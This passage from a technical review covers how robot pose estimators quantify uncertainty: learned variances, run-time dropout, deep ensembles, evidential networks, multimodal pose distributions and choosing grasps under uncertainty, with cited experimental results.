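The method did worse on some household objects. For one rotation component, the intervals covered the true value in 23% of cases for a mug and 31% for a pair of scissors. Both objects look nearly the same from some opposite directions. The predicted uncertainty rose when the mug's handle was hidden, but a single centre and width cannot describe a handle that may point in either of two directions.

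The researchers then passed the variances to an extended Kalman filter, a program that tracks the drone by combining each new pose estimate with the motion measured by inertial sensors. The filter gives less weight to estimates with a large variance. On seven real flights, the average position error was 17.2 cm with one fixed variance for every image and 17.9 cm with the learned variances. It fell to 14.6 cm when the filter also used the learned variances to pick the insulator with the most certain pose estimate as its reference point. On these flights, the learned variances helped the filter choose a reference insulator but did not improve how it weighted the pose estimates.

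One explanation is that the position variances mostly followed the distance to the insulator, which Jantos and colleagues identify as the main source of the variance. A much simpler rule can capture that effect. In *Temporally Consistent Object 6D Pose Estimation for Robot Control*, Zorina, Priban and colleagues (2026) calculate the variance from the number of pixels the object covers in the image, with a separate value along the line of sight. They fit this rule to images with known poses, and it needs no change to the pose estimator. The drone study compared its learned variances only with a fixed variance, so it does not show whether they would beat a rule like this.

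The main weakness of learned variance is that the network learns s from its errors on the training images. If it fits those images better than new ones, s will be too small for the new ones. For an unfamiliar input, such as the cast part in the earlier example, nothing in the training determines s. Jantos and colleagues left out epistemic uncertainty because they can generate synthetic images from every viewing angle. That deals with unfamiliar angles, but not with unfamiliar materials or lighting.

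The loss also assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which can be a poor fit. Sarowar and Kim modelled FoundationPose's past errors as a normal distribution with the same mean and spread. The 90% ranges from this distribution contained the true position in 69% of cases, compared with 85% when they resampled the past errors directly.

### Dropout at run time

Dropout began as a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step, so that the network does not come to depend on any one of them. After training, all the units are normally left on. In 2016, Gal and Ghahramani proposed keeping dropout on after training, running the network many times on the same input, and treating the spread of the results as epistemic uncertainty.

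The justification for using dropout comes from Bayesian statistics. Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and ideally a prediction would average over all of them in proportion to their probability. That calculation is far too large for a modern network. *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks* (Feng, Durner and colleagues, 2021) explains that running a network with dropout is equivalent to sampling its weights from an approximation of their probability distribution. Where the training data contain little information about an input, the sampled networks should give different predictions.

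The method requires only one trained network, but it is slow because it runs that network many times per input. *Implicit Virtual Leader* (2026), which studies robots that estimate one another's poses while moving in formation, uses 30 passes per input. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* (2025), which studies how a camera's own pose is estimated, uses 100 passes for the dropout methods it tests. FoundationPose took 0.57 seconds per image for Sarowar and Kim. At that speed, 30 passes in a row would take about 17 seconds.

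The more serious problem is that the answer depends on the dropout rate, which an engineer usually sets by hand. A simple case shows why. Suppose the network's output is the sum of contributions c₁, c₂ and so on from the units in its last layer. If dropout switches off each unit with probability p and scales up the others to compensate, the variance of the output is

variance = p / (1 − p) × (c₁² + c₂² + …)

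The factor p / (1 − p) is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 10% and 1 at 50%. With the same weights, image and training data, the stated standard deviation is therefore three times as large at the higher rate. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), which covers simulated car crashes, calls this dependence on the rate the main criticism of dropout. It uses a variant called concrete dropout, in which the network learns the rate during training.

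The spread can also be hard to interpret. *Implicit Virtual Leader* calculates it separately for the four numbers of a quaternion and averages the results. The average can rank orientations by uncertainty, but as the paper notes, it is not a variance in angle, so it cannot be used in an error budget in degrees. In the camera study, the negative log-likelihood of the average prediction ranked predictions better than their variance did for both dropout methods.

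### Deep ensembles

In 2017, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed training several networks of the same design from different random starting weights. Each network outputs a mean and a variance, and the variance of the combined prediction is

total variance = mean of the variances + variance of the means

The first term is aleatoric uncertainty. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which is the disagreement between the networks. Suppose three networks estimate an object's distance as 600, 603 and 612 mm. The mean is 605 mm, and the estimates differ from it by −5, −2 and 7 mm. The average of the squared differences is 26 mm², which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 mm. If each network also predicts a standard deviation of 4 mm for its own error, the total variance is 16 + 26 = 42 mm², or a standard deviation of 6.5 mm.

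Three networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if their errors are independent and normally distributed, chance alone makes the calculated spread uncertain by about half its value. With ten networks, the uncertainty falls to about a quarter of the spread.

Ensembles generally give better uncertainty estimates than dropout. *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes dropout as less well calibrated, largely because it depends on the dropout rate. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) also attributes the difference to separately trained networks making less correlated predictions than dropout, which only varies one set of weights.

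An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much training, memory and computation as a single network. A sub-ensemble reduces this by sharing most of the network and duplicating only the final layers, but any error that arises in the shared layers reaches every output. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (2025) includes sub-ensembles among five methods for estimating depth from single images.

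### Calibration can be lost between the network and the pose

A pose estimator often runs several networks and algorithms in sequence, and an ensemble can be calibrated at one stage but not at the next. Wursthorn and colleagues measured this in 2024 with their ten copies of SurfEmb. In each copy, a network describes each pixel with 12 numbers that identify a point on the object's surface, and PnP and a refinement step then compute a pose. The mean and standard deviation of the ten poses define a normal distribution. For symmetric parts, the researchers first convert each pose to the equivalent one nearest a reference pose, so that differences due only to symmetry do not count as disagreement.

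Their uncertainty calibration score compares expected and observed frequencies. For each of the levels 10%, 20% and so on, they count how often the true value lies below the corresponding point of the predicted distribution. With perfect calibration, it lies below the 10% point in 10% of cases, and a graph of observed against expected frequency is a straight diagonal. If A is the area between the actual curve and the diagonal, then

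score = 1 − A / 0.25

Wrong spreads alone can produce an area of at most 0.25. For comparison, unbiased predictions whose standard deviations are all half or all double the correct size would score between 60% and 65%.

The network's own output on T-LESS, the dataset of industrial parts, scored 96.0% with eight copies. The poses scored lower at every later stage.

| | T-LESS | YCB-V |
|---|---|---|
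| Orientation before refinement | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| Orientation after refinement | 79.6% | 69.3% |
| Position without depth data | 65.2% | 33.6% |
| Position refined with depth data | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 96.0% figure may be too favorable. Each copy learns its own 12-number code for the surface, and the researchers rescaled the codes to a common range before comparing them. Some of the measured spread could come from differences between the codes instead of uncertainty about the surface point. The decline from 88.5% to 79.6% is unaffected because both figures describe orientations.

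Refinement probably lowers the score because it reduces the differences between the ten poses more than it reduces their error. If all ten move towards the same slightly wrong orientation, their spread shrinks but most of the error remains. For position, the problem is that PnP greatly magnifies small image errors along the line of sight. In the earlier example, one pixel of width corresponded to 10.7 mm of distance. If all ten copies place an object too far away, the true value lies on the same side of the prediction every time, and the score falls even when the spread is right. Wursthorn and colleagues could not explain why depth data improved the position score on YCB-V but lowered it on T-LESS.

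An engineer who uses such a chain should therefore check calibration on the final pose that the robot will use, because a good result for the network alone is little evidence that this pose is well calibrated. The published scores also leave out the first step, detection, because the researchers used each object's true position to crop the images for SurfEmb. In a real bin, a detector would choose the crops and sometimes get them wrong. The researchers also excluded objects that were less than 10% visible or covered fewer than 1,024 pixels.

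Wursthorn and colleagues suggest making the PnP step part of the network, so that training accounts for its effects. *Co-op* (2025) takes this approach for objects absent from the training data. It trains a network to predict matches and a confidence for each, using a version of PnP that passes the pose error back to the network. The network learns to give low confidence to matches that would make the pose less accurate.

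### Comparing different estimators

If several suitable pose estimators already exist, comparing their outputs can replace training ten networks. In *Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Object Pose Estimation*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2020) ran two or three estimators on the same image and used the average ADD between pairs of poses as the uncertainty. Their estimators were versions of DOPE, a keypoint network trained entirely on synthetic images. Two versions had different designs but were trained on the same images, and the third was trained on images from a more realistic generator.

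On photographs of 28 toy groceries, the disagreement between the first two versions had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the actual error of the basic version. The correlation was only 0.26 for DOPE's own confidence score and 0.45 for GUAPO, which samples alternative keypoint positions from the heatmaps. A small network trained to measure disagreement, using a third of the photographs and their true poses, raised the correlation only to 0.58.

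They then used the disagreement to choose between camera views. In 125 simulated sequences of 45 images, picking the view with the least disagreement gave an average ADD of 3.5 cm, compared with 4.9 cm when they picked by DOPE's confidence. Always picking the best view would have given 1.0 cm, so picking by disagreement gave about a third of the possible improvement over picking by confidence.

In the final test, a real robot arm viewed a cluttered workspace from six positions, then tried to grasp one of four grocery items using the most certain pose estimate. Each method had 20 attempts.

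| How the robot chose its view | Stable grasps | Unstable grasps | Missed the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOPE's own confidence | 35% | 10% | 55% |
| GUAPO | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Disagreement between two estimators | 90% | 10% | 0% |

The difference between 18 and 7 stable grasps out of 20 is too large to be due to chance. But DOPE was often wrong on these objects, which left more room for improvement than a current estimator would. Newer methods have also since outperformed ADD disagreement. Quentin and Goehring found that MaskVal, which compares the estimated pose with the object's outline, did better both on a dataset and on a robot. In the simulated grasps described earlier, a threshold on ADD disagreement predicted success only slightly better than a prediction that ignored the image.

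Disagreement between two estimators is measured in millimetres, but it cannot be used as an error bar. Estimators that differ by 10 mm may both be within 5 mm of the true position, or both be 50 mm away from it. Wursthorn and colleagues state that the method does not produce uncertainty estimates. An engineer can still use the disagreement to rank poses, or compare it with measured errors to find a suitable threshold.

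### When all the networks are wrong together

An ensemble reveals only the errors on which its members differ. Suppose each of N networks makes errors with standard deviation σ, and the errors of any two networks have correlation ρ. Then, on average,

squared spread of the networks = (1 − ρ)σ²

squared error of their mean = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

As ρ rises, the spread shrinks and the error of the mean grows. The results below are for ten networks that are each typically wrong by 10 mm.

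| Correlation between errors | Spread of the networks | Typical error of their mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 mm | 3.2 mm |
| 0.5 | 7.1 mm | 7.4 mm |
| 0.9 | 3.2 mm | 9.5 mm |

When the networks' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the real error is three times the spread of their predictions. Adding more networks does not help, because even infinitely many would have a typical error of 9.5 mm.

Networks trained on the same synthetic images can easily share errors. If the images show a steel part as dull but the real part is polished, every network may mistake the same reflection for an edge. Similarly, if the 3D model is 2% too large, each network that uses only colour images will place a part that is 800 mm away at about 816 mm, so their estimates will agree but be wrong. A wrong outline from a shared detector or an error in the camera's measured focal length also affects every network.

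Shi and colleagues' results are the closest evidence on whether varied training data help. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.64 to 0.68 when one estimator had learned from the more realistic image generator and the other from the less realistic one. It was 0.50 to 0.55 when both had learned from the same images. Varied data may not explain this difference, because the two ranges describe the errors of different estimators, and GUAPO, which needs no second estimator, also ranked errors better on the one trained with realistic images. Using all three estimators gave 0.62, slightly less than either mixed pair. The two estimators in the successful grasping test shared their training images, so disagreement can still be useful without varied data.

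### Evidential networks

Dropout and ensembles both need several predictions per image. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, proposed a way to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single one. Their network outputs four numbers for each quantity it estimates: γ, ν, α and β. These define a distribution over possible means and variances, and the uncertainties follow from simple formulas:

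estimate = γ

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

ν acts like a count of imaginary measurements supporting the estimate. With ν = 4, α = 3 and β = 50 mm², the aleatoric variance is 25 mm² and the epistemic variance is a quarter of that, so the standard deviations are 5 mm and 2.5 mm. During training, a penalty equal to the size of the error times (2ν + α) makes the network less likely to assign a lot of evidence to wrong estimates.

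On nine standard regression datasets, the method matched or beat dropout and ensembles, with five predictions each, in negative log-likelihood, and took about a third of the time. The datasets are tables of figures on subjects such as house prices and concrete strength, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work for poses.

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found that the data cannot determine all four outputs, because the likelihood depends on them only through three quantities: γ, α and β(1 + ν) / (να). In the example above, changing ν from 4 to 0.25 and β from 50 to 12.5 mm² leaves the third quantity at 20.8 mm², so both versions fit the data equally well. But the aleatoric standard deviation falls from 5 to 2.5 mm, and the epistemic one rises from 2.5 to 5 mm.

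The penalty on errors has to determine ν, and it lowers ν fastest where the network makes large errors early in training. The reported epistemic uncertainty therefore mostly reflects how quickly the network learned each region of the data. This often ranks uncertainties sensibly, because networks tend to learn slowly where data are scarce or difficult. The sizes of the uncertainties are less reliable. In an experiment with artificial data whose noise had a standard deviation of 3, the network's aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7. Meinert and colleagues conclude that the method is a heuristic and that only relative differences in its uncertainties are meaningful.

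Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, extended the criticism to evidential methods for classification and counting. They compared the methods' outputs with a reference distribution of how much predictions would vary if the network were retrained on fresh data, and found that the two do not match. They note that many applications need only a ranking of inputs by uncertainty, for example to find those least like the training data. A ranking is not enough for a robot that must decide whether an error will exceed 5 mm.

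Researchers still use evidential methods in robotics. *MS-MEM* (2026), on robots that explore cluttered scenes, gives each possible grasp two evidence counts, adds to them as new camera views arrive, and gradually reduces the weight of older evidence. Adding counts is fast and simple, but two nearly identical views contribute almost twice the evidence of one, even though the second adds little new information.

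### Objects the network has not seen in training

Most of these experiments used estimators trained on the specific objects in the test. Newer estimators accept any object with a 3D model, and their confidence scores have the narrower purpose of ranking candidate poses. FoundationPose starts from many candidates, refines them and scores each against the others. According to *Tracing Back Error Sources to Explain and Mitigate Pose Estimation Failures* (2026), it then outputs the highest-scoring candidate, and its accuracy can fall severely when objects are symmetric or mostly hidden. Caraffa, Boscaini and Poiesi (2025), in *Accurate and efficient zero-shot 6D pose estimation with frozen foundation models*, also use a score to rank candidates. The top-ranked pose may still be bad if all the candidates are bad.

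Two methods estimate uncertainty for objects that lack a complete 3D model. *UA-Pose* (2025) starts with a partial model, uses the model's uncertainty to estimate how reliable each pose is, and selects the images that would best fill the gaps in the model. *UnPose* (2025) uses an image-generating network to predict the hidden parts of the object and the uncertainty of that prediction, then corrects the prediction as new views arrive. Both methods address uncertainty about the object's shape, which is a different problem from reflections on a fully modelled part.

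Dropout and ensembles are harder to apply to these estimators because they require modifying or retraining a large network. Comparing the poses from two existing estimators avoids this, as does Sarowar and Kim's resampling of past errors, which needs no access to the network's internals.

A new object, however, may have no past errors to collect. Sarowar and Kim tested this case using errors from similar images of 12 other objects. The rank correlation between estimated spread and actual error was 0.44 for position, compared with 0.65 when the errors came from the same object. For rotation, it fell from 0.40 to 0.10, so the spread gave almost no information about the actual error. This is probably because rotation errors depend heavily on an object's shape, while distance and visibility affect position errors in similar ways for most objects.

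Even so, errors borrowed from other objects improved simulated grasping. When the planner relied on FoundationPose's single pose, 81.4% of grasps succeeded. When it chose grasps that also worked for other plausible poses, the success rate was 85.4% using errors from other objects and 85.9% using errors from the same object. A rough error distribution was therefore almost as good as a precise one for choosing a grasp that tolerates typical errors.

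## What if several poses fit the image equally well?

A best pose with a spread around it poorly describes the possibilities when very different poses would produce the same image. The mug with its handle at the back is a mild case. The handle could point in any direction that the mug's body hides, and the middle of that range is a possible direction, so one estimate with a wide spread is crude but not absurd.

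The image of a distant flat marker can fit two poses almost equally well. Many robots locate objects with AprilTags, printed black-and-white squares whose corners a program can match to known positions. Suppose the top edge of a marker 100 mm wide leans 30° away from the camera. If it leaned 30° towards the camera instead, its outline would be almost the same. The only difference comes from perspective, which makes the nearer edge look longer. With a focal length of 600 pixels, the top and bottom edges differ in length by 12 pixels at half a metre but by only a third of a pixel at 3 metres, where ordinary image noise hides the difference. The average of the two poses is a marker that faces the camera squarely. At 3 metres, that marker would look 20 pixels tall, but the real one looks about 17 pixels tall, so the average is wrong.

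In *SteinPnP*, Lardinoit, Lee and colleagues (2026) filmed a real AprilTag as its distance from the camera grew from 2 to 5 metres. The estimated tilt began to jump rapidly between angles as the tag got farther away.

A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average of the possible poses, even if that average is not a possible pose. Suppose tilts of +30° and −30° are equally common among training images that look alike. Always answering 0° gives a squared error of 900. Always answering +30° gives 0 half the time and 3,600 the other half, for an average of 1,800, so training favours 0° even though it is never the true tilt.

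### Symmetry and hidden features

A plain cylinder looks the same from every viewpoint after any turn about its axis, so a camera cannot determine its rotation about that axis, and no task depends on it. A mug with its handle hidden is different because another viewpoint could reveal the handle, and a robot that has to hang the mug on a hook needs to know where the handle is.

Printing on a symmetrical object can show its orientation when its shape alone can't. *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation* (2026) gives the example of distinctive design elements on manufactured goods. A depth camera captures only the cylindrical shape of a can, but a colour camera also captures its label. The label's direction matters when a robot stocks a shop shelf, but not when it throws the can away.

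The BOP competition's lists of symmetries can account for the cylinder but not the mug, because the mug's pose is ambiguous only from viewpoints that hide the handle. If an estimator gets the hidden handle's angle wrong, the benchmark counts an error even though the image doesn't show enough to determine the angle.

In a factory, which ambiguities matter depends on the task. *Object Pose Distribution Estimation for Determining Revolution and Reflection Uncertainty* (Hagelskjær, Arapis and colleagues, 2025) covers two nearly cylindrical parts of an injection device made by Novo Nordisk. The first part must be inserted the right way round, but its rotation about the long axis doesn't matter. The second must also be rotated correctly, and only a small square recess shows either its rotation or which end is which, so the scan can't determine the pose when the recess faces away from the sensor.

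Their network scores 720 candidate orientations, covering every degree of rotation with either end forward, and converts the scores to probabilities. The program accepts a prediction of which end is forward if that direction has at least 99% of the probability. It accepts a full pose if 99% lies within a 15° range. The researchers tried this on 200 real scans of each part.

| | Scans with an accepted answer about the ends | Scans with an accepted full pose |
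|---|---|---|
| First part | 87% | 4.5% |
| Second part | 43% | 31% |

Every accepted answer was correct. For the ends of the second part, zero errors in 86 answers is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 3.4%. The first part's full pose was almost never certain, because sensor noise obscured the small indent that shows its rotation. That rotation does not affect the insertion, so a robot that required the full pose would have rejected nearly every usable part.

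### From one bell curve to a score for every pose

The simplest pose distribution is a normal distribution over small changes to the best pose. Six numbers describe each change, three for the shift and three for the rotation (its unit axis multiplied by its angle). A six-by-six covariance matrix gives the size of each error and how the errors are correlated, for example when a sideways shift tends to accompany a rotation. This representation is compact and fast, and it works well when only one pose fits the image.

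A single normal distribution fails badly on the distant marker. Suppose the true tilt is equally likely to be near +30° or near −30°, with a standard deviation of 2° around each. A normal distribution with the same mean and variance peaks at 0° and has a standard deviation of 30°. It places 58% of its probability within 24° of zero, where the true tilt almost never lies. A deep ensemble has the same defect if a program summarises its poses by their mean and standard deviation.

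The Bingham distribution is a counterpart of the normal distribution for rotations. It gives a rotation, written as a unit quaternion q, the density

p(q) = exp(qᵀAq) / Z

where A is a symmetric four-by-four matrix and Z makes the total probability 1. The quaternions q and −q describe the same rotation, and the formula gives them equal density, as it should. A Bingham distribution can concentrate around one rotation or spread evenly over every turn about one axis, which suits a cylinder. But it cannot have two separate peaks, so the marker requires a mixture of at least two. Jin, Funk and colleagues (2025), in *SE(3)-PoseFlow*, consider such mixtures slow and numerically unstable.

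Another approach drops the formula for the shape. As Hagelskjær and colleagues explain, Implicit-PDF, a method from 2021, uses a network that takes an image and one candidate rotation R and outputs a score f(R). The program scores an evenly spaced grid of rotations and normalises the results:

probability of R = exp f(R) / sum of exp f(R′) over all grid rotations R′

A grid of candidate poses can represent two peaks, a ring or any other pattern that its spacing can resolve, but it needs many candidates. A grid with 5° spacing needs about 119,000 rotations. Adding positions every 5 mm within a 100 mm cube multiplies that by 8,000, to roughly 950 million poses.

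*SpyroPose* (Haugaard, Hagelskjær and Iversen, 2023) uses a pyramid of grids to avoid scoring every pose on a fine grid. The program scores a coarse grid of poses, keeps the promising cells, splits them into smaller ones and repeats. Halving a cell along all six dimensions gives 64 new cells, so a program that kept 500 cells at each level would score 32,000 at the next, no matter how fine the grid was. According to *Reliable Object Pose Estimation*, a thesis from the University of Southern Denmark, the pyramid reduces the number of evaluations by many orders of magnitude. However, a low score on the coarse grid can permanently exclude the correct pose, because the program doesn't search that region again.

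### Generating poses with flow matching

A network can generate candidate poses instead of scoring them. Diffusion and flow matching models start with random poses and move them in steps until they fit the image. If two poses are plausible, some of the random poses should end up at each.

Jin and colleagues use flow matching on colour and depth images. A standard detector first crops the object. An existing image network, DINOv2, extracts features from the colour crop, and a second network extracts features from the measured 3D points. For each training example, the program draws a random starting pose and joins it to the true pose by a path. The position moves in a straight line,

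position at time t = (1 − t) × start + t × truth

while the orientation turns at constant speed through the smallest angle that connects the two rotations. The network sees a pose somewhere along this path, together with the image features and t, and learns to predict the velocity that carries the pose to its destination.

This training also minimises squared error, so the network learns an average velocity, but that average depends on the current pose. Most training paths that pass close to a tilt of +30° near their end finish at +30°, so a candidate there continues to +30°, while another candidate ends at −30°.

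To estimate a pose, the program adjusts 50 random candidates in five steps, which lets it process about 10 images per second. It then measures how well each candidate fits the 3D points and keeps the best 40%. The table compares the results with those of GenPose, an earlier diffusion method, by the percentage of poses within each tolerance.

| Dataset | Tolerance | GenPose | SE(3)-PoseFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
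| REAL275 | 5° and 2 cm | 52.1 | 48.8 |
| REAL275 | 10° and 5 cm | 84.0 | 89.1 |
| YCB-V | 5° and 5 cm | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| YCB-V | 10° and 5 cm | 63.8 | 68.2 |
| LM-O | 5° and 5 cm | 32.2 | 35.2 |
| LM-O | 10° and 5 cm | 48.2 | 53.7 |

The new method is better at the loose tolerances and on LM-O, but GenPose is slightly ahead at the stricter tolerances on the other two datasets. The strictest tolerance, 2 cm, is larger than the 15 mm of clearance in the earlier bracket example, so a pose counted as correct in this table may still make a finger hit the part.

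The comparison is also a poor test of the distribution's quality. On YCB-V at the loose tolerance, the score is 68.2% after the selection step but only 54.7% before it, which means many of the raw candidates are bad. The selected candidates are more accurate, but their proportions no longer reflect the probabilities the network learned. Jin and colleagues describe the uncertainty as calibrated, yet they report neither coverage nor any other calibration measure.

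### Keeping candidates at both poses

SteinPnP needs no training because it works from matches that another program has found between image points and 3D points. Given the expected noise in each match, the probability of any pose follows from how far the projected 3D points fall from their matched pixels. The hard part is finding all the high-probability poses and weighting them correctly.

The program maintains 100 candidate poses and moves each one repeatedly according to

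step for x = average over candidates y of [k(x, y) × g(y) + r(x, y)]

Here k(x, y) is close to 1 for similar poses and close to 0 for dissimilar ones, g(y) is the direction in which the probability rises fastest at y, and r(x, y) pushes x away from y. The first term moves the candidates towards likely poses. The second keeps them from all converging on the most likely pose, so their spread reflects the uncertainty.

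Lardinoit and colleagues found that this standard procedure fails on flat targets in two ways. Candidates that start near one pose do not cross the improbable region to reach the other. When candidates do reach both poses, the share at each pose depends on where the candidates started instead of on how probable that pose is.

To fix the first problem, the program draws three matches at random for each candidate, adds noise to them and solves for the pose. If several poses fit the three matches, it keeps the one that best fits all the matches. Different draws lead to different poses, so both tilts of a marker usually get some candidates. To fix the second problem, the program groups the candidates into clusters after 140 updates, estimates the total probability around each cluster, and adds or removes candidates until each cluster's share of the candidates matches its estimated probability.

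The researchers then tested whether the resulting distribution is statistically correct by comparing it, for each problem, with a reference distribution computed by a slow but thorough sampling program. They measured the difference using squared maximum mean discrepancy, which is about zero when two sets of samples come from the same distribution. The table shows medians over 1,800 simulated views of flat targets. DLSU and EPnPU are existing solvers, to which the researchers added a normal distribution for the pose error.

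| Method | Discrepancy from reference | Median rotation error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SteinPnP | about 0 | 8.2° | 0.98 s |
| SteinPnP without corrected shares | 0.056 | 8.2° | 0.67 s |
| DLSU | 0.065 | 8.4° | 0.14 s |
| EPnPU | 0.116 | 8.5° | 0.007 s |
| Reference sampler | about 0 | not given | 34.7 s |

SteinPnP's best guess is hardly more accurate than the other methods', and its rotation errors vary widely, with the middle half spanning 64°. Describing the ambiguity better gives the robot a record of the alternative pose, but does not show which pose is correct.

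Agreement with the reference is also a narrower test than coverage, which measures how often the distribution contains the true pose. Both programs use the same noise model for the matches, so if that model is wrong, they can produce the same wrong distribution. In the simulations, the noise model was correct. On real video from TUM RGB-D, a set of indoor recordings, the researchers used the known camera pose to discard every match more than three pixels out of place, which a robot could not do because it does not know the true pose. SteinPnP's coverage remains untested when some matches are badly wrong.

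A similar ambiguity arises in robotic surgery. A suturing needle is an arc of a circle, and a single camera's view of a circle fits two different tilts, as with the marker. *PinPoint* (d'Almeida, Watts and colleagues, 2026) tracks such a needle through an endoscope using 50 candidate poses that attract and repel one another in much the same way. It also uses the position of the gripper holding the needle, which supplies the distance that a single camera lacks.

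The experiments compared PinPoint with a particle filter, an older method that moves 3,000 candidate poses at random and discards the unlikely ones. In normal motion, the average errors were 1.0 mm and 13.8° for PinPoint, and 5.0 mm and 63.3° for the filter. In video where the experimenters forced the needle to rotate, PinPoint kept two distinct groups of candidates in 83.6% of frames and the filter in 28.9%, although the paper's conclusion gives 93% and 41%. Neither pair of figures can be checked against a correct value, because nobody established in how many frames both tilts fitted the image.

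In every two-group frame where the researchers could assign the true pose to a group, it belonged to PinPoint's larger group. This is good for accuracy, but PinPoint probably gives the wrong tilt too much weight. A frame counted as having two groups only if the smaller one held at least 10% of the weight, so if the weights were calibrated, the true pose should be in the smaller group at least 10% of the time. However, consecutive video frames are so similar that they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

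### Choosing a grasp that works for every likely pose

Given a distribution, a robot does not have to settle on a pose before it grasps. It can compare grasps directly and choose

best grasp = the g that maximises the sum over poses T of p(T) × s(g, T)

where p(T) is the probability of pose T, and s(g, T) is the chance that grasp g succeeds if T is the true pose. This extends the sum that Naik and colleagues use to predict the success of one planned grasp.

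In this example, a mug's handle is on the left with 60% probability and on the right with 40%. The success rates in the table are invented.

| Grasp | If the handle is on the left | If the handle is on the right | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle, on the left | 95% | 5% | 59% |
| Handle, on the right | 5% | 95% | 41% |
| Rim, from above | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If a robot picks the more likely pose and then the best grasp for that pose, it reaches for the left side and succeeds 59% of the time. Gripping the rim is clearly the best choice overall, even though it is not the best grasp for either pose. Reaching for the left handle becomes the better choice only when the robot is more than 83% sure that the handle is on the left.

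The same calculation applies to other decisions that depend on the pose. Naik and colleagues also use it to decide where a mobile robot should stand. In their illustration, an uncertainty of about 45° in the object's orientation leaves five possible positions for the robot's base relative to the object. The arm can reach the grasp from three of them, so the chance of reaching it is 60%.

The idea predates neural pose distributions. Johns, Leutenegger and Davison (2016), in *Deep Learning a Grasp Function for Grasping under Gripper Pose Uncertainty*, trained a network on simulated grasps of 1,000 objects. The network scores 8,712 combinations of gripper position and angle from one depth image. The program then replaces each score with an average of the scores around it, weighted by the probability that an imprecise arm ends up at each neighbouring position. This lowers the score of a good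 grasp right beside a bad one, so the robot chooses a grasp with more room for error.

The experimenters studied uncertainty in the gripper's position, not the object's. The calculation is similar because a grasp depends mainly on the gripper's position relative to the object. The table gives success rates for a real arm grasping 20 everyday objects. For the second column, the experimenters roughly tripled the arm's measured uncertainty.

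| Target | Arm's own uncertainty | Increased uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the object | 75.2% | 64.8% |
| Highest score | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Highest averaged score | 80.3% | 70.1% |

With the larger uncertainty, the grasp with the highest raw score did slightly worse than aiming for the middle of the object. At the arm's own uncertainty, averaging improved success by only 2.3 percentage points, so it helps mainly when errors are large. Johns and colleagues averaged over a single normal distribution, which would not cover a case where the handle could be on either side.

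Jin and colleagues did cover that case. They used EquiGraspFlow, a network that generates grasps by moving random gripper poses towards good ones. For each possible pose of a mug, the network proposes a direction in which to move the gripper, and the program follows the average direction. When the handle is hidden, the proposals for reaching it from the side conflict with each other, and the gripper ends up above the mug. On a real arm, this method succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with the handle hidden and in all 10 with it visible. Using a single pose succeeded in 6 trials with the handle hidden and 9 with it visible.

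The overall difference, 19 successes against 15, is suggestive at most. A gap at least this large would occur about 18% of the time if the two methods were equally good. Averaging directions is also riskier than averaging chances of success. The mug can be grasped from above whatever the angle of its handle, but for an object without such a grasp, averaging directions could lead the robot to a point between two good grasps, where its grasp would fail.

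Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DA-GRD*, study a robot that has to find an object by touch because somebody moved it after the camera took its picture. The program keeps 256 possible poses, each a position and heading on the table, rather than averaging them, and calculates where the planned grasp would be for each. It then looks for one grasp that lies within 10 mm and 10° of the calculated grasps for at least 70% of the probability. If it finds one, the robot grasps. If not, the robot probes the object or the empty space around it, rules out the poses that contradict the result, and tries again.

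In simulations with ten objects, they compared this rule with one that continues until the pose itself is known to within a standard deviation of 4 mm and 5°.

| Rule for when to stop touching | Object lifted | Lifted by the intended part | Average touches |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grasp suits 70% of the probability | 84.7% | 57.3% | 4.13 |
| Pose is known precisely | 78.2% | 57.6% | 7.70 |

Getting precise knowledge of the pose took almost twice as many touches and did not improve the overall result. It did help with some simple shapes, such as a cube, which the robot lifted by the intended part in 82% of trials, compared with 58% under the other rule. On a real robot, the 70% rule lifted six objects in 71.7% of trials but held them by the intended part in only 38.3%, so its stated 70% is evidently too optimistic. Wang and colleagues attribute some of the simulated failures to a flat representation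 of the object, which cannot distinguish contacts at different heights. On the real robot, the touches also moved the object.

Maximising the average chance of success treats all failures alike. If one grasp works for 90% of poses but crushes the part in the rest, a grasp that works for 85% and otherwise misses the part may be preferable. Enwerem and Kalyanaraman (2026), in *Variational Neural Belief Parameterizations for Robust Dexterous Grasping under Multimodal Uncertainty*, optimise conditional value at risk, the average result over a chosen worst share of outcomes. They describe the uncertainty with a mixture of normal distributions. The method raised success in simulation, but on a real arm both it and a version with one normal distribution succeeded in every test, so the hardware trial cannot show which is safer.

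### Choosing where to look next

In the mug example, gripping the rim succeeds 80% of the time. If the robot could see the handle, grasping the handle would succeed 95% of the time. Another look could therefore raise the success rate by up to 15 percentage points, which the robot has to weigh against the time it takes to move the camera.

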